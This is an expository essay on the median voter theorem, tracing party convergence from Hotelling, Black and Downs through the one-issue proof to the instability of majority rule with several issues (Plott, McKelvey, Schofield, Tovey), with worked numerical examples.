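# The median voter theorem and party convergence when politics has more than one issue

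## Voters and parties as points on a line: Hotelling, Black and Downs

The median voter theorem applies to majority voting on a single issue. Suppose the possible positions on the issue lie along a line, and each voter likes a position less the further it is from their favourite. Then the favourite of the middle voter, who has half the electorate on each side, beats any other position in a majority vote. Political scientists use this result to predict that two parties that want only to win will both adopt the middle voter's position, or one very close to it. They call this convergence.

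The median voter theorem belongs to the spatial model of politics, which treats voters and parties as points and disagreement as the distance between them. The model can also cover more than one issue, for example with taxes on one axis and immigration on another, so that voters are scattered over a plane. Whether two parties still converge on the middle of the plane is a much harder question, and theorists have given conflicting answers since the 1960s. The one-issue version grew out of separate work on shops, committees and parties, which textbooks often treat as one.

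### Two shops on a street

Economists modelled shops as points on a line before they modelled voters and parties that way. In the 1920s they usually assumed that every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so a tiny price cut captures the whole market. The American mathematician and economist Harold Hotelling thought this unrealistic. In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) imagined buyers spread evenly along a street with two shops. Each buyer needs one unit of the same product and buys it wherever the price plus the cost of carrying it home is lower. A shop that raises its price a little then loses only the customers near the boundary between the two territories.

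Hotelling's numerical example has a street 35 units long, with shop A 4 units from the left end and shop B 1 unit from the right end. Carrying goods costs 1 per unit of distance. Each shopkeeper keeps adjusting the price to whatever earns most against the other's current price, until A charges 36 and B charges 34. A then serves 18 units of the street and earns 648, while B serves 17 and earns 578. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither shop can earn more by changing only its own price.

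Next he let B choose a location. B's profit rises as B moves closer to A, because B keeps all the buyers on its far side and wins some of those in between. So the shops crowd together. Hotelling disliked this result, because competition makes some buyers walk farther than they would if the shops stood at the quarter points of the street, where no buyer would have to walk more than a quarter of its length. He also thought the result very general, since "distance" could stand for any quality on which tastes differ, such as the sourness of cider. He blamed the same mechanism for making cider too homogeneous and Methodist and Presbyterian churches too much alike.

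Hotelling also applied his argument to politics in a short passage. He wrote that Republicans and Democrats each copy the other's platform as far as they can instead of offering voters contrasting positions, and that each candidate "pussyfoots". The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but had moved almost all the way to the Republican position. Committed free-traders would still prefer them to the Republicans, and supporting a high tariff brought in money and votes from groups in between.

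That argument needs the free-traders to turn out and vote. Hotelling saw that the equivalent assumption mattered, at least for shops. If distant customers buy less as their total cost rises, B may lose more trade at the far end of the street than it gains in the middle, in which case it will stop some way short of A. Even so, he expected the shops to remain closer together than the public interest required.

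### What went wrong with the prices

Half a century later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that the conclusion about shops does not follow. Hotelling had overlooked that a shopkeeper can cut the price far enough to take the rival's entire market, including the people who live next door to the rival.

An example shows when undercutting pays. Suppose a street is 100 units long, carrying goods costs 1 per unit of distance, and shops A and B are at 40 and 60. Hotelling's formula gives both a price of 100, so each serves half the street and earns 5,000. But if A drops its price to just under 80, even a buyer at B's door does better by walking the 20 units to A, so A sells to the whole street and earns nearly 8,000. B would then change its price too, and there is no pair of prices that neither shopkeeper would want to change. If the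 shops are instead at 20 and 80, A would have to charge less than 40 to capture everyone and would earn under 4,000, so both keep their original prices. When shops are placed symmetrically, there is no equilibrium in prices if they are closer together than the quarter points, so the model makes no prediction in the region where the shops were supposed to end up.

d'Aspremont and colleagues then repaired the model by letting carrying costs grow with the square of the distance. Stable prices now exist wherever the shops stand, but those prices shrink in proportion to the gap between the shops. Neighbours have to sell cheaply. Each shopkeeper therefore gains by moving away from the other, and they finish at opposite ends of the street, the reverse of what Hotelling had claimed.

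The political version avoids this problem because parties have no prices to cut, so a party can move next to a rival without setting off a price war, as a shop would. *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* (Osborne 1995), a survey of the field, sets out the game that political theorists use. Two candidates choose positions at the same time. Each cares only about winning and knows how the voters' opinions are distributed. Every citizen votes, and votes for the nearer candidate.

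Suppose the issue is public spending on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale is the *issue space*, the set of positions anyone could take. A voter who likes 30 best has an *ideal point* of 30, and a party that promises 40 has a *platform* of 40. Suppose also that voters are spread evenly over the scale and vote for the nearer party. A party at 40 facing a party at 70 wins everyone up to the halfway mark of 55, which is 55 per cent of the vote. Its rival can tie by moving to 60, or take 59.5 per cent by moving to 41, but then the first party has a reason to move too. The only stable pair of platforms is 50 for both. If one party moves to 52, the other keeps everyone up to 51 and wins. A pair of platforms from which neither party gains by moving alone is an *equilibrium*.

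When voters are spread evenly along the scale, the median voter is at its midpoint. In general the two positions differ, and Osborne shows that both candidates choose the median voter's position.

### Black's committee

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, arrived at the middle voter by studying how committees decide, without sellers or parties, in an article published in 1948. According to *Duncan Black*, a page-by-page summary by Vlek (2009), committee members face a set of motions that each of them can rank. Black looked for a motion that could defeat each of the others by a simple majority in a head-to-head vote. Such a motion is a *majority winner*, also known as a Condorcet winner after the eighteenth-century French theorist who studied the problem before Black. There can be at most one, and there may be none.

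One of Black's illustrations was the legal school-leaving age. If five committee members have ideal ages of 13, 14, 15, 17 and 18, the member at 15 is the *median voter*, with two colleagues on either side. Against 17, the age of 15 wins by three votes to two, with the support of the members at 13, 14 and 15. Against 14, it wins by the same margin with the members at 15, 17 and 18. It is the majority winner because, against any alternative, the median member and everyone on the side away from that alternative prefer 15, and together they form a majority. The average of the five ideal ages, 15.4, does not affect the result. If the member at 18 came to want 21, the average would rise and the committee would still choose 15.

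The result needs *single-peaked preferences*, which means that on each side of the ideal point, a member likes an option less the further away it is. Someone whose ideal is 17 must prefer 16 to 15, and 18 to 19. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) explains that the condition does not restrict comparisons across the peak, so this member may rank 15 above or below 18. This condition is weaker than the rule in the spending example, where every voter backed the nearer platform. With an even number of members, the two middle ideal points may tie, and Black let the chair decide.

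Single-peakedness can fail for ordinary reasons. A committee member might want children to stay in school until 18 and finish a full course, with leaving at 14 to start work as second choice and leaving at 16 as the worst option. If one colleague ranks the ages 14, 16, 18 and another ranks them 16, 18, 14, then 14 beats 16, 16 beats 18, and 18 beats 14, each by two votes to one. Whatever age the committee picks, a majority prefers another. Vlek reports that Black regarded the lack of a majority winner as "by no means exceptional" once preferences stop being single-peaked.

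*Duncan Black and group decision-making* (Igersheim, 2025) uses archives to reconstruct a bitter dispute over priority between Black and the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book on social choice overshadowed Black's work for years. American researchers promoted Black's work from the 1960s onwards, and he eventually became known as the "founding father" of public choice, the study of politics with economists' tools.

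### Downs and the parties' motives

Arrow also supervised the doctoral thesis in which Anthony Downs brought parties into the theory. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) complained that economists either left government out of their models or told it to maximise social welfare, without asking why the people running it would want to. A coal miner's work serves society by supplying coal, but the miner does it for the wages, and Downs wanted the same kind of account for politicians. He hypothesised that parties devise policies only to win votes, and want votes only for the income, prestige and power of office, so any good policy is a by-product. He developed the argument at length that year in a book, *An Economic Theory of Democracy*.

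Downs borrows Hotelling's street and turns it into a left–right scale from 0 to 100. All voters agree on the order of the parties along it, and their preferences are single-peaked. A party may move towards its neighbour but not past it, because voters would see a leap as a sign of unreliability. If most voters sit near the centre, parties that start at 25 and 75 both move towards 50. Downs also describes electorates in which the parties would move away from the centre, though the textbook version tends to leave this out. He defines "political equilibrium" more strictly than most later authors, requiring both that no existing party wishes to move and that no new party could successfully form.

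Downs's scale measures ideology, whereas Black's measures positions on a single question, such as the school-leaving age. Downs thought ideologies existed because voters do not have time to compare parties on everything. They judge a party by its general outlook and treat that as a sample of its stands. Even the founding one-dimensional model of party competition therefore covered many issues, which it combined into one line. Downs assumed that real opinions fit on one line, but whether they do is a question for evidence.

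Hindmoor notes in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* that textbooks now routinely attribute the median voter theorem to Downs, although Miller traces the formal model to Black. Black's theorem identifies the position that would win if somebody proposed it, regardless of anyone's ambitions. Predicting that two parties will adopt that position also requires Downs's assumption about their motives, or something like it. Parties that care about policy for its own sake could stay away from the median even when Black's theorem holds.

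The two results connect at one point. Osborne notes that in the price-free game, both candidates can settle on the same position only if that position is a majority winner. Without a majority winner, they cannot converge.

### More than one issue

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) state in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's result breaks down once candidates can disagree along two or more axes. If taxes and immigration both matter, each voter's ideal position is a point on a plane, and a single middle point may not exist. A majority winner would have to be a median in all directions, meaning that every straight line through it leaves half the voters on each side. Osborne describes such positions as exceptional. Without one, any platform a party adopts loses to some other platform.

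One group of theorists concluded that with several issues there is no stable position, so majority rule could lead to almost any outcome. Others hold that the parties stay near the centre anyway. Miller thinks the common description of majority rule as "chaotic" in higher dimensions is probably exaggerated, and some models restore a stable outcome by treating each voter's choice as probabilistic. A third view is that parties adopt platforms a good distance apart and stay there.

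Hotelling glimpsed a difficulty for the third view when he spread his buyers over a plane and still expected the outlying sellers to move in towards the cluster. The line midway between two platforms, at right angles to the path joining them, separates one party's voters from its rival's. If a party moves straight towards its rival, this line shifts in the same direction and the party gains votes, in a plane just as on a street. Anyone who argues that additional issues drive parties apart therefore has to say whether the issues themselves outweigh this incentive, or whether some other change made along with them does, such as allowing voters to stay home when both parties are too far away.

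## The view that two parties converge on a single issue

When politics has one issue, each party has an incentive to move towards its rival until it reaches the median voter's position. The proof is short, and theorists mostly argue about which of its assumptions are needed for the parties to converge.

### The theorem and its proof

Osborne states the theorem for the game without prices, in which two candidates simultaneously choose positions on a line, knowing where the citizens' ideal points lie. The candidates care only about the election result, and prefer winning to tying and tying to losing. Citizens' preferences are single-peaked and symmetric, so a citizen likes two positions equally if they are the same distance from their ideal point. Everyone votes sincerely, meaning for the candidate whose position they prefer. This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both candidates choose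 the median ideal point.

A losing candidate can always tie by copying her rival's position, because two identical candidates split the vote evenly. So a loser always has a reason to move, and any equilibrium must be a tie.

If the candidates tie but are not both at the median, they either share some other position or hold two different ones. If their positions differ, neither is at the median, because a candidate there would be winning. Either way, one of them can move to the median and win outright, so the tie does not last.

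The only remaining possibility is that both candidates are at the median, where they tie and either would lose by moving away. Osborne also assumes that the ideal points leave no gap along the line, which guarantees a single median. With an even number of voters and a gap in the middle, any position between the two central voters would be a median.

The proof relies on the fact that no rival position beats the median, as in Black's committee. *Symmetric Nash equilibrium of political polarization in a two-party system* (Kim, Jeong and Baek, 2022) proves this for any finite number of voters. With an even number of voters, a rival may tie with the median but cannot beat it, because at least half the voters are at the median or on the opposite side of it from the rival.

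### Seven voters

Suppose seven voters have ideal points at 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the median voter is at 5. The voters at 5, 7, 8 and 9 prefer 5 to any platform on its left, and the voters at 1, 2, 3 and 5 prefer it to any platform on its right. So 5 gets at least four of the seven votes against any other platform. It beats 4 or 6 by four to three, and 10 by five to two.

If one party is at 3 and the other at 8, the halfway mark is 5.5 and the party at 3 wins by four votes to three. The party at 8 can win by moving to 6, which lowers the halfway mark to 4.5 and gives it the voters at 5, 7, 8 and 9. Before then, the party at 3 can stay where it is if it cares only about winning. If it would like a bigger majority, it can jump to 7 and win by five to two. Whether it stays or jumps, it loses its lead once its rival reaches 6, and then it has to move. It can win from 5, again by four to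 three. The party at 6 then cannot win from anywhere, and can tie only by moving to 5.

These seven voters form two camps with a single person between them, so parties can converge without many voters in the middle. Hindmoor similarly points out that an electorate with one cluster of voters on the left and another on the far right still has a median voter. In the simulations in *A computational model of spatial politics* (Campbell and Ackland, 2026), competition between two parties reduced polarisation even when the distribution of voters had two peaks.

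Miller (2004) argues in a student handout, *Party Competition for Votes*, that if parties really behave this way, voters should not care much who wins, elections should be close, and the parties should often replace each other in office without big changes in policy.

### Conditions the theorem can do without

According to Osborne, candidates competing on a single issue still end up at the median if they choose positions in a fixed order or whenever they like. A candidate who has to go first chooses the median, because any other position lets the rival win, and the rival then chooses the median too. A governing party at the median therefore loses nothing by going first on a single issue. This undercuts Downs's view that the governing party is at a disadvantage because it must commit itself on each issue before the opposition does.

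Convergence does not require voters' preferences to be symmetric either, as long as there is some limit to how lopsided they are. Without a limit, everyone between the median and a candidate to its right might prefer that candidate, who would then tie with a rival at the median without moving toward it. The assumption that preferences are single-peaked is harder to drop. Osborne suspected that even small departures from it could let the candidates settle far apart, though in 1995 he knew of no systematic study.

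Part of the theorem extends from a single contest to a legislature. Suppose each of five districts elects one member, and their median voters stand at 30, 40, 45, 60 and 70. If each party must run on one national platform, both choose 45, the median of the medians. A party that moved to 50 would win the districts at 60 and 70 and lose the other three. The parties converge in this way if candidates put their party's majority ahead of their own seats. If each candidate cares only about her own seat and can shift the party's position slightly, she will pull it towards her own district's median. Osborne shows that there may then be no equilibrium.

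The theorem assumes that people vote sincerely. Strategic voters would also vote sincerely when there are only two candidates and voting takes no time or effort, because voting for the candidate they like less can never help them.

If voting takes effort, the candidates still converge, but usually not on the median. In John Ledyard's model, which Osborne summarises, citizens weigh the trouble of voting against the chance that their vote decides the election. If one candidate moves slightly away from the other, the people who care most about the difference turn out to vote. Both candidates therefore settle where the electorate's total satisfaction is greatest. That point is the median if dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance from a voter's preferred position, and the average if it grows with the square of that distance. In the seven-voter electorate both are 5, but if the voter at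 9 moved out to 16, the average would rise to 6 and the median would not change. Since the candidates offer the same thing, nobody votes in this model. Voters who stay home because both parties are too far away create a different incentive, which matters much more for whether the parties separate.

### Parties that care about policy

Osborne, drawing on work by Donald Wittman, Randall Calvert and John Roemer, shows that two parties still converge on the median when they care only about how close the enacted policy is to their own ideal, and not about winning office. This holds if their ideals lie on opposite sides of the median and both know where the median is.

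Suppose the median voter is at 50, the left party's ideal policy is 20 and the right party's is 80. If the parties stand at 40 and 60, they tie, and the policy is equally likely to be 40 or 60. If the left party moves to 41, it wins for certain, giving up one point of policy to remove an even chance of ending up with 60. The right party prefers 58 to 41 and would win at 58, so it moves there. The left party then has a reason to move in again, and this continues until both are at 50. A party must win to enact its policy, so caring about policy pushes it towards the median almost as strongly as caring about office does.

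The argument fails if both parties lean the same way. Suppose their ideals are 20 and 30 and the median is still 50. The party that prefers 30 can stand there and beat a rival at 20. The rival could win only by moving to the right of 30, which would give it a policy it likes even less, so it prefers to lose. If both parties instead stand at 40, both would like the policy to be further left, but a party that moves left on its own loses, and the policy stays at 40. Any shared position from 30 to 50 is stable in this way, so the median voter may get a policy well away from 50 even though the parties have converged.

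The result also depends on the parties knowing where the median is. If they know, a small move toward it can turn certain defeat into certain victory, which gives both parties a reason to move to the median. If they are unsure, a small move changes the odds only slightly, so a party can accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for a policy it prefers if it wins.

Osborne proves that the platforms must then differ. If both parties offered the same platform, at least one of them would prefer something else and could move a little towards its ideal. If it won, it would get a better policy, and if it lost, the rival would enact the platform they had both offered before. The party that moves can't end up worse off and may end up better off, so two identical platforms cannot be an equilibrium.

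An example shows how far apart they stand. Keep the ideals at 20 and 80, and suppose the parties know only that the median is somewhere between 40 and 60, with every position in that range equally likely. Let the left party stand at $a$ and the right party at $b$. The left party wins if the median is below the halfway mark, $(a+b)/2$, and winning rather than losing improves the policy, from its point of view, by $b-a$. So it chooses $a$ to maximise

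$$\frac{(a+b)/2-40}{20}\times(b-a).$$

As the left party moves toward the center, the first factor, its chance of winning, rises, and the second, its gain from winning, falls. Their product is greatest at $a=40$ for any position of the right party between 40 and 60. The same calculation puts the right party at 60. If the range of possible medians narrows to between 45 and 55, the parties move to 45 and 55, and if they know the median exactly, they take the same position.

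The parties diverge here only if they have policy goals and face uncertainty. Without uncertainty, parties with policy goals return to 50, as before. Parties that want only office also choose 50 under uncertainty, because it is the middle of the range. If each party cares about policy but also values office as much as 10 points of policy, they stand at 45 and 55. If each values office as much as 20 points, they meet at 50. This fits Calvert's result, reported by Osborne, that platforms shift gradually as candidates care more about office.

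This example has only one issue, and the parties are still 20 points apart. So when parties separate in a model with several issues, the cause may be uncertainty about the voters combined with policy goals, rather than the extra issues.

Convergence also requires voters to believe what candidates promise. Osborne describes an argument by the economist Alberto Alesina in which candidates can promise anything without penalty and the winner can do as she likes once in office. Voters then ignore the promises and choose the candidate whose own favourite policy suits them better. She enacts that policy, so there is no convergence. If the same politicians or parties face each other repeatedly, their wish to protect their future prospects can restore some of the moderation.

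### Downs on divided electorates

Downs did not think that two parties always converge. His 1957 article includes an assumption missing from the theorem, that when a party moves toward the center, extreme voters at its end of the scale may abstain because they see no significant difference between the parties. He notes that this is equivalent to the elastic demand that the economist Arthur Smithies added to Hotelling's street model in 1941, in which distant customers buy less.

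Whether the parties converge depends on where the voters are. If most voters sit near the centre, each party gains more votes by moving towards it than it loses at the edges, and the two converge. If voters cluster around two points far apart, Downs argued, each party gains more votes by moving outwards than it loses in the middle, so the parties move apart.

Anthony Downs thought that if voters clustered at two opposite extremes, each change of government would reverse policy, and half the country would always feel that the other half was imposing on it. If one side kept winning, the other would probably revolt. He concluded that two-party democracy is stable only when voters' opinions are distributed roughly like a bell curve.

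Suppose that the seven voters will not vote for a party more than 2 away from their ideal point. With both parties at 5, only the voters at 3, 5 and 7 turn out. A party that moves to 3 now wins by three votes to two, because the voters at 1, 2 and 3 support it and its rival keeps only those at 5 and 7. The rival can answer by moving to 7, where it attracts the voters at 7, 8 and 9. The voter at 5 is then 2 away from each party and could vote for either. With the parties at 3 and 7, neither can win outright by moving, so they stay apart.

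With the same turnout rule and voters at 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7, a party gains nothing by leaving 5. So in this example the parties separate only when voters form two camps and some abstain.

Voters in this example stay home because both parties are too far away, whereas the extremists in Downs's article stay home because the parties look too much alike. If extremists abstain for Downs's reason, a party that moves outwards to win back its own also widens the gap between the platforms, which gives the rival's extremists a reason to vote too. Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro (2004) argue on similar grounds in *Strategic Extremism* that wanting to turn out their own supporters does not by itself keep parties apart.

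### Two rereadings of Downs

Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, argues that the textbook account simplifies Downs so much that it is misleading. He points out that Downs himself denied that two parties must converge on the centre when the distribution of voters has two peaks and extremists abstain. Grofman then breaks the standard model into fifteen assumptions.

Five of the assumptions describe the contest, which has two parties, one round of voting, one winner and one constituency, and is won by whoever gets the most votes. Three concern the platforms, which lie on a single line, are well defined, and are visible to every voter. Neither voters nor parties look further than the next election. Voters vote if they expect to gain more from voting than they give up, and they choose the nearer party, splitting evenly if the parties offer the same thing. The parties care only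 about winning, know where the median voter is, and each act as a united team.

Grofman thinks that if almost any of these assumptions fails, the parties are likely to remain some way apart. He accepts that competition pulls them towards the centre but thinks that other forces usually offset this pull, partly or largely.

His case is strongest on primaries, in which a party's supporters choose its candidate. Kim and colleagues model a version of this with voters spread evenly from −2 to 2. Each half of the line belongs to one party, so the parties' median voters are at −1 and 1. Each party has two candidates, who must keep the same position in the primary and the final election. If all four stand equally far from 0, none of them gains by moving. A candidate who moves inwards loses the primary to her party colleague, and one who moves outwards loses the final election. This holds for any distance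 from 0 to 1.

Kim and colleagues simulated candidates who started at random positions and took turns moving to a winning one. The candidates most often settled at a distance of about 0.7, closer to the party median than to the overall median. The researchers acknowledge that their model relies on candidates not moving back to the centre after the primary.

Osborne had covered much of the same research nine years before Grofman and judged the incentive for two candidates to take similar positions "rather robust". The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, since candidates can have good reasons to take similar positions without taking identical ones. But Grofman overstates his case in claiming that "almost any violation" of the assumptions would prevent convergence. He changes one assumption at a time, and some of these changes do not prevent it. For example, parties with policy goals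 still meet at the median if they know where it is and their ideal positions lie on opposite sides of it.

Two decades later, the economist Mellacher (2025), in *Recovering the Original Downs Model of Spatial Party Competition*, returned to chapter 8 of Downs's book, which contains the argument about party positions. He thinks later writers left out two of its assumptions, that voters ignore parties that are too far away and that a party cannot leap over its neighbour. To study the effects of these assumptions, he built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which individual voters and parties follow fixed rules. The voters sit at whole-number positions from −10 to 10 and support the nearest party if it is close enough. Instead of banning leaps, Mellacher lets parties move only one step at a time. He defends this with expert ratings of European parties, which rarely show a dramatic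 shift from one survey to the next.

Mellacher simulated contests among four to eight parties, using 3,000 artificial electorates. Stable arrangements were far more common when parties moved in small steps and voters ignored distant parties than when parties could move anywhere and everyone voted. This supports Downs's belief that his assumptions allowed for several parties.

Downs argued that competition among three parties settles only if parties cannot leap over one another. Otherwise the two outer parties squeeze the middle one until it jumps to the outside, and the process repeats without end. Mellacher replies that the squeezed party does not need to jump. If two parties may share a position, it can copy its stronger neighbour, who then has a reason to move away, and the instability returns. If they may not share a position, the ban on leaping undermines the result that two parties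 converge on the median, because a party just to the right of the median with its rival further right would be unbeatable and could stay there for ever.

Mellacher confirms that two parties converge when the distribution of voters has a single peak, but finds that they may not meet at the median. If the peak is at one end of the scale and voters ignore distant parties, both parties settle between the median and the peak.

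With two clusters of voters far apart, Mellacher finds an equilibrium with one party at each cluster, as Downs expected. He also finds equilibria that he calls unconvincing, in which both parties are at the same end. Downs's own rule excludes those, but it gives no equilibrium when one cluster is larger than the other, because the party at the smaller cluster could move straight to its rival's position and tie. Under Mellacher's rule, that party stays where it is and loses every election, because a single step towards the larger cluster wins it no new voters.

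## The view that several issues leave no stable position

With a second issue, positions lie on a plane instead of a line. Otto Davis and Melvin Hinich first formally analysed two-party competition in this setting in the late 1960s. The parties still have a reason to move toward each other, but there is usually no pair of positions where both would stay.

### Why the parties still approach each other

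Suppose one axis shows public spending and the other immigration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Voters are spread evenly over this square and vote for the nearer party, and the parties stand at (20, 20) and (80, 80). The line halfway between the platforms, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the two parties' voters. Here it is a diagonal of the square, so each party gets half the vote.

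If the first party moves to (30, 30), the midpoint moves from (50, 50) to (55, 55) and the halfway line shifts with it. The party gains a strip of voters, loses nobody and gets 59.5 per cent of the vote. The rival can respond in the same way.

In this electorate both parties settle at (50, 50), the middle of the square. Every straight line through that point divides the square into equal halves, so a party that moves away in any direction while its rival stays there gets less than half the vote. The parties converge, as they would with only one issue.

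### A median in all directions

The square is a special case. When two parties share a position and one moves slightly away, it wins every voter on its side of the line halfway between the two positions. With one issue, it can only move left or right, and the median voter's position is safe against both moves. With two issues, it can move in any direction, so the shared position has to be safe against all of them.

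A party's position is safe only if it is a median in all directions. Any other position has a straight line through it with a majority of the voters on one side. A rival can take a position a step towards that majority, at right angles to the line. If the step is short enough, the majority lies beyond the halfway line between the two parties, so the rival wins. This never works against a party at a median in all directions, because wherever the rival goes, the halfway line is parallel to a line through the median and further out, so at most half the voters lie beyond it.

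Different platforms are no more stable than identical ones. As with a single issue, the parties must tie in any equilibrium, and a tied party will move if some position beats its rival's. So if every position loses to some other, there is no equilibrium.

Osborne (2025), in the textbook draft *Models in Political Economy*, shows that when parties choose positions in turn and there is no majority winner, the party that chooses second always wins. With several issues, then, Downs was right that a governing party suffers from having to commit itself first.

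### Three voters who cannot settle

Three voters are enough to show the problem. Put A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (3, 6), and let each prefer the nearer of two positions. Any line parallel to AB that passes inside the triangle has a majority, A and B, on one side. A median in all directions would therefore have to lie on AB, and by the same reasoning on BC and CA. No point lies on all three sides, so there is no majority winner.

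The natural compromise is (3, 2), the average of the three ideal points. The table gives the distance from each voter to that position and to five others.

| Position | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| (7, 4) | 8.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| (7, −3) | 7.6 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| (−6, 4) | 7.2 | 12.6 | 9.2 |

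The compromise loses to (3, 0) by two votes to one, because A and B are nearer to (3, 0). That position loses to (1, 1.5), which A and C prefer. And (1, 1.5) loses to (3, 2), which B and C prefer, so the voters are back where they started.

Majority votes can also lead outside the triangle. B and C prefer (7, 4) to (1, 1.5), so (7, 4) wins two to one. Three majority votes have now replaced the compromise, (3, 2), with a position that all three voters like less.

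The web explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* gives a method for continuing this sequence. The proposer picks a majority and draws a line with the current position on one side and every member of that majority on the line or on the other side. The proposer then offers a position directly across the line and slightly closer to it. From (7, 4), crossing the line through A and B leads to (7, −3), which both of them prefer. From there, crossing the line through A and C leads to (−6, 4), which wins with their two votes. Each of these positions is further from the compromise than the one before.

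### Plott's pairing condition

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a position $x^*$ is a local equilibrium, meaning that no nearby position can defeat it. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) lists his assumptions: the number of voters is finite, each voter's satisfaction changes smoothly with position, and at most one voter has an ideal point at $x^*$. Under these assumptions, $x^*$ is a local equilibrium if and only if all the other voters can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions.

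In symbols, let $U_a(x)$ measure how much voter $a$ likes position $x$. The gradient $\nabla U_a(x^*)$ is an arrow at $x^*$ that points in the direction in which $a$'s satisfaction rises fastest. Voters $a$ and $b$ form a pair if

$$\nabla U_a(x^*) = -k\,\nabla U_b(x^*) \quad \text{for some } k>0.$$

When voters care only about straight-line distance, each arrow points at the voter's ideal point. The ideal points of each pair then lie on a straight line through $x^*$, on opposite sides of it but not necessarily at the same distance. A move that pleases one voter in a pair displeases the other, so no move attracts a majority. Miller notes that Black anticipated this result in a 1951 book with R. A. Newing.

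Suppose five voters are at (50, 50), (20, 50), (70, 50), (50, 10) and (50, 80). The voter at (50, 50) has one voter on either side on the first issue and one on either side on the second, so (50, 50) is a majority winner. If the voter at (50, 80) moves 10 points on the first issue, to (60, 80), then (55, 49) beats (50, 50) by three votes to two, with votes from (70, 50), (50, 10) and (60, 80). No other position is a majority winner either, so there is no longer an equilibrium.

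The assumption about ideal points at $x^*$ matters because a majority winner can exist without symmetry if enough voters have the same ideal point. If two voters at (3, 2) join the three at the corners of the triangle, a rival position needs the votes of A, B and C to beat (3, 2). Any move from a point inside the triangle is a move away from at least one corner, so (3, 2) is a majority winner even though the corner voters do not pair off. McKelvey and colleagues give a similar example and another with voters spread evenly over a disc, where an off-centre point becomes a majority winner if enough extra voters share it as their ideal.

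### Electorates too large to pair off

Theorists often treat a large electorate as a continuous cloud, in which nobody can pair individuals. McKelvey and colleagues replaced the pairs with cones. With two issues, a cone is a wedge of directions fanning out from $x^*$, and the opposite cone fans out the other way. Write $\mu^*(A)$ for the share of voters whose arrows at $x^*$ point into cone $A$. Then $x^*$ is a majority winner if and only if

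$$\mu^*(A)=\mu^*(-A) \quad \text{for every cone } A.$$

The theorem requires that the share of voters whose ideal point is exactly $x^*$ be negligible. It also requires that if a voter does not benefit from a small move from $x^*$ in some direction, that voter does not benefit from a larger move in that direction either. With this second requirement, the result covers large moves as well as small ones, which makes it stronger than Plott's.

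Rotating a line through $x^*$ shows why the condition must hold when voters care only about distance. Suppose every line through $x^*$ splits the electorate in half, and turn one of these lines through a small angle. One end sweeps some voters onto the left side while the other end sweeps some off it. Since the line still splits the electorate in half, the two groups are equal in size. A turning line can sweep any wedge, so every wedge holds as many voters as its opposite. Voters in opposite wedges can be at different distances from $x^*$, so this condition is weaker than the full mirror symmetry that earlier theorists had used.

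The condition is still very demanding. An electorate with three separate clusters of voters usually fails it, and so does one that is symmetrical except for a slight bulge on one side. McKelvey and colleagues thought an equilibrium in a continuous electorate would be "a rare event".

### How rare it is

Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, quantifies the probability that no position is stable when voters' ideal points are placed at random. Earlier work had shown that the probability of an equilibrium is zero with three or more issues, or with two issues and an odd number of voters. The case of two issues and an even number of voters is harder to judge. If five voters are at the corners of a regular pentagon and a sixth is at the center, a rival to the sixth voter's position needs four votes to win but can get at most three, even if every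 ideal point shifts slightly.

Tovey proved that such cases soon become rare. With $2m$ voters, the probability of an equilibrium is below

$$\frac{\sqrt{8\pi m}}{e^{\,m-1/(12m)}}.$$

The formula gives about 3 per cent for 12 voters (Tovey's text gives 2) and less than a tenth of one per cent for 20. The proof rotates a line through half a circle about one voter's position. If that position is an equilibrium, the two ends of the line must meet the remaining voters in strict alternation, which almost never happens by chance when there are many voters.

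These probabilities come from a test that a position passes only if no rival beats it. A position that loses to a single rival by one vote fails, just like one that loses heavily to almost every rival. In a large and nearly symmetrical electorate, some position may come very close to being an equilibrium even when none exists.

The test also depends on how voters combine issues. In his textbook draft, Osborne considers voters who add up their distances on each issue, like someone walking along city blocks, instead of measuring in a straight line. With two issues, the point that combines the median position on each issue is then a majority winner. In the triangle this point is (3, 0). It lost to (1, 1.5) under straight-line distance, but now it wins with the votes of B, who is 3 away from it and 6.5 from the alternative, and C, who is 6 away from it and 6.5 from the alternative. So a second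 issue does not remove the resting point by itself, but it does when voters also combine the two issues in something like the straight-line way.

### The theorems of McKelvey and Schofield

In 1976, Richard McKelvey studied majority rule with at least two issues, a finite number of voters who each prefer the nearer of two positions, and no majority winner. He showed that for any two positions $x$ and $y$, there is a finite sequence of positions from $x$ to $y$ in which each position after the first beats the one before it. The sequence can even end at a position that every voter likes less than some alternative, as the sequence that led to (7, 4) did.

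Miller's explanation is that, without a majority winner, every position loses to some other position further from the middle of the electorate. A sequence of votes can therefore move outwards, as the one in the triangle did, until it reaches a position far enough out to lose to $y$. The last vote then selects $y$.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result well beyond preferences based on straight-line distance. Voters' preferences need only be continuous, with no two voters having identical preferences in any small region. The result also covers any other voting rule under which exactly one side wins, however the voters divide into two camps. Almost all positions then belong to a single cycle, unless the boundary of the cycling region meets extremely restrictive conditions. McKelvey concluded that someone who designs the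 agenda can generally reach almost any position.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem concerns a policy that moves smoothly, with some majority favouring its direction at every moment. It assumes that each voter's satisfaction also changes smoothly with position. If all the directions that majorities favour at a position lie within one half of the space, the policy cannot circle back nearby. Otherwise, it can move in small loops. If small loops are possible almost everywhere, a smooth path of this kind links almost any two positions.

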